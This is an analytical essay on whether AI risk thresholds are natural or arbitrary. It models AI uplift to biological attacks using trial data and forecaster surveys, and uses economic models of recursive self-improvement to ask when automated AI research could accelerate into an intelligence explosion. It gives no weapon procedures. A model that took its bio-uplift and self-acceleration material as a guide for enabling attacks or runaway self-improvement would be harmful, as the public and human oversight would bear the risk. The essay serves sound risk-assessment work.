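Suppose 20 people a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people on average. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. If AI raises each person's chance to 0.5%, the expected toll rises to 10,000. AI could also lead more people to try by making an attack seem easier, or increase the harm by helping someone find a more dangerous agent.

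In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) splits the calculation for attacks by individuals and groups of up to five into six factors: the number of people with the education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

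He then asks what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of all people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus, and also helped with planning. Without new safeguards, he estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The plausible range for the higher probability is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed his model, and their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

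Righetti puts the extra damage at about $100 billion a year, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy. But 10 percentage points is not a natural threshold, because the total rises in proportion to each factor. If the other factors stay fixed, a 5-point increase from better laboratory help adds about half as much risk as a 10-point increase.

Many of the experts he interviewed also doubted that any single technical barrier blocks every attempt, or that removing one would make attempts certain to succeed. They described several imperfect layers of defence. If AI doubles the share of people who get past each of two layers, four times as many get through both. The overall risk therefore rises faster than any one ability, but without a sudden jump.

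### How the pool of capable people grows

We can also think of AI as lowering the skill a person needs. Suppose skill follows a bell curve and is measured in standard deviations (about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average). The table shows what happens as the skill required falls in even steps. The last column assumes that 1,000 people in the world want to carry out an attack and that their skill is distributed like everyone else's.

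| Skill required, in standard deviations above average | People per million who have it | Chance that at least one of 1,000 would-be attackers has it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 32 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 74% |
| 2 | 22,750 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 158,700 | almost 100% |
| 0 | 500,000 | almost 100% |

Each step adds more capable people than the one before. Going from 4 to 3 adds about 1,300 people per million, and going from 1 to 0 adds about 341,000. But the proportional increase shrinks with each step, from about 110-fold at the first to about threefold at the last. The dangerous part of the curve therefore comes late if one counts people added and early if one uses the proportional increase, and no point on the curve passes the rescaling test.

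The last column looks more like a threshold, because the chance that at least one would-be attacker is capable goes from low to almost certain within two steps. But where the steep rise occurs depends on how many people want to attack. With 10 of them instead of 1,000, the chance would be about 1% at a requirement of 3, 21% at 2 and 82% at 1. The real pool is probably smaller than the table implies, since people who want to attack rarely have the expertise, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. A smaller pool delays the rise without changing its shape.

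Patience has a similar effect. Righetti estimates that the number of would-be attackers who keep going roughly halves with each doubling of the time required. Of those who put in at least a month, about 16% would last six months and 8% a year. By this estimate, if AI cut the time needed from twelve months to eleven, the share who lasted long enough would rise by less than one percentage point. Cutting it from four months to three would raise the share by about eight points.

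### Novices and experts

Companies and researchers often distinguish between helping novices and helping experts, which could separate two kinds of danger. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people with relevant doctorates, 20 million people with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others could afford the equipment. He estimates that about 20%, 1% and 0.1% of these groups, respectively, could do the laboratory work, rising to 40%, 11% and 1% with the AI help he imagines. The number of capable people would double to 60,000 among those with doctorates and rise from 200,000 to 2.2 million among those with science or engineering degrees.

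So it matters a great deal which people a model can help, but the boundary between the groups is a line drawn on a continuum. Righetti notes that education is only one way to sort people, and he stops his analysis at two years partly because a graduate who spent longer learning laboratory skills could earn a doctorate instead. A model that improves steadily would help the best-prepared graduates first and then less prepared ones, without suddenly becoming able to help "novices" at any stage.

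### Known and novel agents

AI can help more people make what experts can already make, or it can extend what the best experts can do. Righetti calls the first the proliferation of known skills and the second novel risk. The first mainly increases the number of people who could succeed, while the second can increase the harm from each success. His main estimates cover only known skills, so he treats them as something like a lower bound. Adding help with finding new agents would raise his estimate of expected deaths from 14,000 to about 50,000 a year.

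Biological agents have a natural threshold at a reproduction number of 1, because an agent that starts an epidemic differs in kind from one that harms only the people exposed in the attack. But a model's ability to help someone find such an agent can improve gradually. Novelty is also a matter of degree, since a new agent may be a slight variation on a known one or something nobody has described.

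Righetti's proposed threshold for this ability is met if most of a panel of judges think a design is likely to behave like COVID-19. He suggests that "likely" might mean a better than one-in-three chance of a reproduction number above 1. This combines a natural threshold, the reproduction number of 1, with a cut point, the one-in-three chance.

Hardly anyone has measured how much AI helps experts with new agents. Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices, according to a METR (2026) post by a member of the team behind the largest laboratory trial of novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

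### Answering questions and guiding the work

A model can answer difficult questions without being able to guide someone through a whole procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap. But novices also seem to miss out on much of what a model knows, because they ask the wrong questions or cannot tell which answers are good.

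Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that there was a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing. This is right for a person who would never have found the pieces, because their chance of success rises from zero. The difference is less clear across a population. Some people would have found everything in a week, others in a year, and others never, so the number who could succeed grows gradually as answers improve.

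The chance that a model correctly guides someone through a whole procedure stays low and then rises fast as models improve, like the chance of getting every part of a long answer right on a language test. People in a laboratory can usually try again, which makes the rise more gradual. So "can guide someone through the whole process" describes the upper part of a curve, and a policy has to specify how often the guidance must work.

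### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good answers from AI models lead to success in the lab. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone.

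The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Before the random assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a stock list, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

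On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier.

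Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

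These figures come from simplified work. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, so fewer would probably have succeeded in real conditions. The trial may also have understated how much AI can help. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and people with more practice or more than eight weeks might have benefited more from the models. But the people who used the models most did not do noticeably better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

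### Practical skill as a bottleneck

Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If lack of these skills blocked every novice, models could get much better at biology without increasing the danger, which would then rise suddenly once a model could teach them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and describes skill as often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people.

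Active Site's trial gives some reason to doubt that the barrier is absolute. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for anyone without a mentor. Five people finished all three core tasks using only the internet. In Musheno's picture of a ladder and a gate, people could get through the gate with difficulty, at least in this simplified version. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's lack of laboratory experience.

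Some of what looked like clumsiness in the trial came from the models' bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants had to make a plan using only a computer before any practical work, and the models often got the plan wrong. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But the notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable plan on their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

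That puts the success rate at the practical stage as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so one bottleneck may have disappeared within about a year. But it was one step in one of three core tasks, and people still had to complete the rest. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so the size of the change is unknown.

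### Why a trial cannot locate a threshold

Even a perfect repeat would say little about where a threshold lies, because success is rare and chance has a large effect on small numbers. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6% to 12%. The number of people needed in each group to detect this is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.06 and 0.12, n is about 350, or 700 people in all. If the researchers look only for an improvement, as Hong and colleagues did in their main test, the figure falls to about 280 per group.

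The trial had about 76 people per group, which its designers thought was enough because they expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the low success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Locating a cut point is even harder. Karnofsky suggested 10% as a "substantial chance" of success. Researchers would need about 3,500 people per group to tell a true success rate of 9% from one of 11%. The trial's four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, so they don't establish whether the models of 2025 were above or below 10%, even for simplified tasks. Anthropic calls the range where tests show neither low nor high risk the "zone of ambiguity".

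A single trial also can't show whether success jumps or rises continuously as models improve. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with successive generations of models, and each trial takes a long time to set up. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR recommends a trial about every six months, which is too infrequent to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous rise.

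### What forecasters expect

Researchers lack laboratory data on stronger models, so they have asked people to estimate how risk would change. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

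The two figures behind the fivefold rise compare a world with none of those abilities to a world with several, so they don't show whether the risk rises in a step or gradually. AI has probably met one of the conditions already. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score on a par with teams of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial's result shows that such a score may be a poor guide to how novices perform in the lab.

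A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked about intermediate levels. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the trial's results were out. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, and their forecasts were the least accurate of any group.

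Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found higher success rates with AI:

| People with AI who finish the core tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
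| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The median forecast of risk rises almost in a straight line, by about 0.020 points for each extra percentage point of novice success over the first interval and 0.024 over the second. There could still be a step between the three levels, and individual forecasters may expect steps in different places that the median doesn't show. Still, as a group, the forecasters did not treat any level of novice success as the point where the danger begins.

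The forecasters expected slow progress, with 7% of people succeeding if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved on tests faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, and these forecasters had not seen the evidence that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes. The speed of the change is therefore much less certain than its shape.

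### What "meaningful uplift" can mean

"Meaningful uplift" has no fixed size, and which uplift looks largest can depend on the measure. Righetti estimates that AI raises the share of people who could do the laboratory work from 20% to 40% among those with doctorates, and from 0.1% to 1% among those without science degrees. People with doctorates gain far more in percentage points (20 against 0.9), but those without science degrees gain more as a multiple (tenfold against twofold) and account for far more of the newly capable people (1.8 million against 30,000). Righetti assumes that someone without a science degree is 15 times less likely to try than someone with a doctorate, but the newly capable people without science degrees would still make about four times as many attempts a year.

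The baseline matters just as much. Hong and colleagues compared AI with internet access that excluded AI tools. The same model would show less uplift if a company compared it with last year's models or with models anyone can download. If each model is slightly more helpful than the last, every one could pass such a test while the total danger grew. A usable definition therefore has to state who gets the help, what they are trying to do, how long they have, what they could use otherwise, and how large an increase counts. These are all choices, although an estimate of harm like Righetti's can give reasons for them.

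The best argument for a natural threshold concerns a person who lacks something essential that has no substitute. A model that supplies it raises that person's chance of success from zero, and a popular model would supply it to millions of people on the day of its release. But different people lack different things, and many can learn the missing part, look it up or get help from someone else. The risk could also jump on the release date without any jump in what models can do, because the company chooses when to release the model.

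A stronger candidate is the point where the user's skill no longer matters, for instance because AI runs an automated laboratory from start to finish. Hong and colleagues note that their trial did not cover AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. If a complete beginner did as well as an expert, a graph of success against skill would be flat on any scale, and only money, intent and outside controls would still limit what a user could do. This would be a difference in kind that people could recognise when it arrived.

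The point where the user's skill stops mattering would be a poor place for a safeguard, though, because most of the increase in danger would come before it. On the bell curve, half of all people are capable by the time the skill required has fallen to the average. The chance that at least one of 1,000 would-be attackers is capable reaches 74% when only about one person in 740 is capable.

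## Does automating AI research have a natural threshold?

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. A better model could speed up research, which would produce the next better model sooner, creating a feedback loop. This loop may have a critical point, much as a population of copies does at a reproduction number of 1. Above that point, each improvement would take less time than the one before, while below it each would take longer.

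### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied a standard economic model of innovation to this loop in 2025, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the same model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let E be research effort, the combined work of people, AI systems and experiments. Leaving out a constant, A increases at the rate

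dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency,

g = E^λ / A^β.

If effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to A and g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up without any added resources if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

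r = λ/β > 1.

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

The table takes λ as 1 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.8 (β = 1.25) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 1.25 (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
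| Third | 17 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Fifth | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenth | 57 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All ten together | 25 years | 10 years | 6 years |

When r is 1.25, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, whereas when r is 1 or less, they would take forever. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, but within the model the two cases differ in kind. This difference passes the rescaling test because relabelling ability cannot make an infinite time finite.

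In this model, if r is below 1, even fully automated research gradually slows down unless somebody adds more chips. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

The model also assumes that running more copies of an AI system is as good as making it smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

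### When people still do part of the work

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the research, measured by the time it used to take, and does it s times as fast as people did. If the rest takes as long as before,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI's speed is unlimited, f/s disappears and the speed-up is 1/(1 − f).

| Share automated (f) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI's speed is unlimited |
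|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

Full automation is a natural end point, because no part of the work has to wait for a person. But research can approach it gradually. If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work only raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 times to 10. The last 1% matters more when AI is faster. At 100 times human speed, automating it doubles the speed-up from about 50 times to 100.

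Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic encountered it when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly argues that AI's effect on research in general depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

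A company can therefore see a large acceleration long before full automation. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind because it was not close to fully automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but rejected the reasoning. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously, by up to a factor of 20 if choosing the direction had taken 5% of the time.

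Bottlenecks can also stop the feedback loop after it has started. Suppose r is 2, AI does 90% of the work, and its speed rises in proportion to A. Progress accelerates at first, but as AI gets faster, the 10% that people do takes up a growing share of the total time. Once AI is nine times as fast as people were at its tasks, the two parts take equally long, so a further 1% gain in AI's speed adds only 0.5% to research effort. Multiplied by an r of 2, that is just enough to keep growth steady. Research is then five times as fast as it was without AI. Beyond that point, further gains in AI's speed add too little to sustain the growth rate, so growth slows unless AI takes over more of the tasks.

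Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and expect AI to cause some, because it will help with some parts of model training more than others. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its speed can at most double. Experiments also need chips, and some new algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs, so a company could find better ideas faster than it could use them.

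Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth can still become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning mathematically infinite growth, within six years. The critical point therefore depends on chips, money and the pace of automation as well as on r, and the same model could be above it at one company and below it at another.

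### How much of the work Claude leads

Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, based on internal messages and documents. It rates work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

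According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that companies may use AI to judge AI's own work.

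The levels are cut points, so the rise may look more sudden than it was. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of it to AL4.

The index also measures who does the work, which doesn't determine how fast the work goes. Suppose Claude does the 26% of the work it leads five times as fast as people would, helps people do another 64% 1.5 times as fast, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Research as a whole would then go 1.7 times as fast. If those speedups were 20 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.5, research would go about three times as fast, but the index score would be the same.

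Anthropic's own estimate is at the lower end of that range. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise between 2024 and mid-2026 in the lines of code each engineer adds per day. Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of the work. If it used to take 40% of the time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

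Most estimates of the speed-up rely on what staff report. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains from AI of 1.4 to 2 times, while researchers at Anthropic reported about four times. METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their work accurately. One of its controlled trials, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

Test scores offer a cruder check. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress on a general capability index in two months. The post raises the question of whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Data from one model isn't enough to tell, since both look the same at first.

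### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the critical point AI research is on. They dropped the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research effort and estimated the effect in three steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and computing power that go into research. Efficiency doubles about once for each doubling of effort, so r is about 1.
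2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.
3. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort. Each point therefore has to make research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the critical point if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

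They then estimated the actual gain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is accurate, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the gain per point even smaller. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

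This conclusion does not depend on the capability scale. If the index's points were half as large, doubling efficiency would add nine points instead of 4.5, and each point would have to add only about half as much productivity.

The estimate of r affects it greatly. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which differ partly in what they cover. The table shows what each would imply if research inputs still tripled every year.

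| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is the highest published estimate, the estimated gain of 9% per point is already above the critical level. That would reverse the conclusion, unless the fourfold gain is greatly exaggerated.

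An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first 12 points, then climbed to four times its original level over the last four. It would have grown by about 3% per point at first and about 28% per point later, so the loop would already be sustaining itself.

Even a self-sustaining loop could be confined to a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as making software run faster. AI could then speed up research on algorithms without improving as fast in medicine or manufacturing. The danger would depend on whether the harmful abilities are among those that improve.

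### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic calls this definition, which replaced earlier wording, a "working operationalization" and says it might add lower or more easily measured thresholds. It has a threshold for AI research because it thinks faster progress could very quickly bring on all the other dangers it tracks.

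Anthropic's threshold, a factor of two, is a cut point on the speed of progress, whereas the critical point concerns whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose two companies fully automate their research and both double their pace, crossing Anthropic's threshold on the same day. At the first, r is 0.8, which is below the critical point, so growth slows as ideas get harder to find and returns to the old pace after four more doublings of efficiency. At the second, r is 1.25, which is above the critical point, so the pace doubles again after five more doublings of efficiency.

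A company could also pass the critical point while still well short of the threshold. This would happen if AI made research only 1.3 times as fast, but each new model added enough to sustain the loop.

A doubling is still a reasonable point at which to become more careful, because it halves the time available for every safeguard. But it is hard to measure, even from inside a company, because progress can also speed up when the company buys more chips or hires more people. Doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress, either. If λ were 0.7, progress would be only 1.6 times as fast.

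*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets separate thresholds for automation and acceleration. A company crosses the automation threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The acceleration threshold is met if AI agents could improve quickly, for instance within a year, enough to be able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to improve this much with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

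Clymer and colleagues think that companies might automate most research without ever crossing the threshold for acceleration. That threshold is closer to a critical point, but the year and the factor of 100 are still cut points. In the first table, an r of 1.25 is above the critical point, yet the second doubling of efficiency takes ten months, which may be too slow to cross the threshold. A company with an r of 0.8 might cross it if its agents started out close to the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

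### Measuring the loop itself

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be algorithms improving faster and faster while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same. No leading company is likely to hold them constant for long. Staff numbers at these companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much progress the extra staff and chips would have brought without such a loop.

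Companies have most of the figures this requires but don't publish them. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the computing power used to train each model since 2024, along with spending on researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these. METR also recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and research spending as early indicators. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes getting this kind of information its first priority.

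The hardest thing to measure is how much each new model adds to research. A company could find out by randomly assigning its researchers an older or a newer model and comparing their results. If the models were one index point apart, the company would have to distinguish a gain of 9% from one of 15%, which would take a very large sample. If they were five points apart, it would have to distinguish a 1.5-fold gain from a twofold gain, which is much easier. But this would measure only the average gain per point, so the company could again miss a rise at the end.

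Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and poorly specified models. Companies could improve the estimates by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, to see how far one can make up for the other. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of the additional staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post would rather study the obstacles to automating particular research tasks, such as AI's need for large amounts of data.

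Any estimate could also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of the period that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate r came before that growth.

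## What happened when models approached the companies' thresholds?

In 2025 and 2026, models came close to several of the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies. Staff then had to decide whether a given model had crossed a threshold, and what would settle that question depended heavily on how the company had worded the threshold.

### The words that set the level

Most thresholds name a dangerous ability and include a word or two specifying how much of it is too much. The table gives examples from three companies. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

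| Company | Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Words that set the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | "significantly" |
| Anthropic | CBRN-4 | Increase what a moderately resourced state weapons programme can do | "substantially" |
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | Automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | "fully" |
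| Anthropic | AI R&D-5 | Speed up the rate of effective scaling | "dramatic" |
| OpenAI | Critical (cybersecurity) | Find unknown flaws in well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them | "many", "without human intervention" |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Bring about a new generation of model in a fraction of the time it took in 2024 | "1/5th", "several months" |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Raise the risk of harm | "heightened", "severe" |

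Words such as "significantly" and "severe" refer to an amount without specifying it. Two evaluators could agree that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 6% to 12% and still disagree about whether that is significant help. "Fully" and "without human intervention" describe an end point, at which no person has to do any of the work. They are the closest these policies come to a natural threshold. But the end point moves, because the job of an entry-level researcher changes as researchers hand more of it to AI.

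Few companies put numbers on their capability thresholds or safeguard targets. In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. None scored above 10% for numerical safeguard targets, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. SaferAI singles out "meaningful uplift" as a phrase companies use without specifying what counts as meaningful, and notes that Google DeepMind does not define "severe harm". The scores cover only written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice.

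Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' skills or the falling cost of getting the most out of a model. This is a serious gap for a capability like autonomous replication, because the threshold can change even if the model doesn't.

A threshold can include a number and still be imprecise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included an early checkpoint for AI research, the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help, but didn't specify a success rate. On METR's original figures, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of nearly five hours, within that range, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes. If the task length that models can handle doubles every four months, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time would take about nine months to reach two hours and 17 months to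 reach eight.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. Under this rule, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"), in May 2025. It had not shown that the risk of novices using its models to make weapons was high, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. The safeguards included programs called classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection against theft of the weights.

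A simple calculation shows how long a company can expect to stay in this position. Suppose evaluators measure a model's ability as m, the threshold is at T, and the measurement error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If they have no other information,

chance that the model is past the threshold = Φ((m − T)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. The chance is 5% when m is 1.64σ below T and 95% when m is 1.64σ above it, so the uncertain stretch is about 3.3σ wide. If σ is one doubling of the time horizon and horizons double every four months, models take about 13 months to cross that stretch. If better tests halve the error, they take under seven. T could be a natural threshold or a cut point, and the calculation would be the same.

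When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy that February, it wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this range the "zone of ambiguity" and wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had supported a large laboratory trial with novices, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

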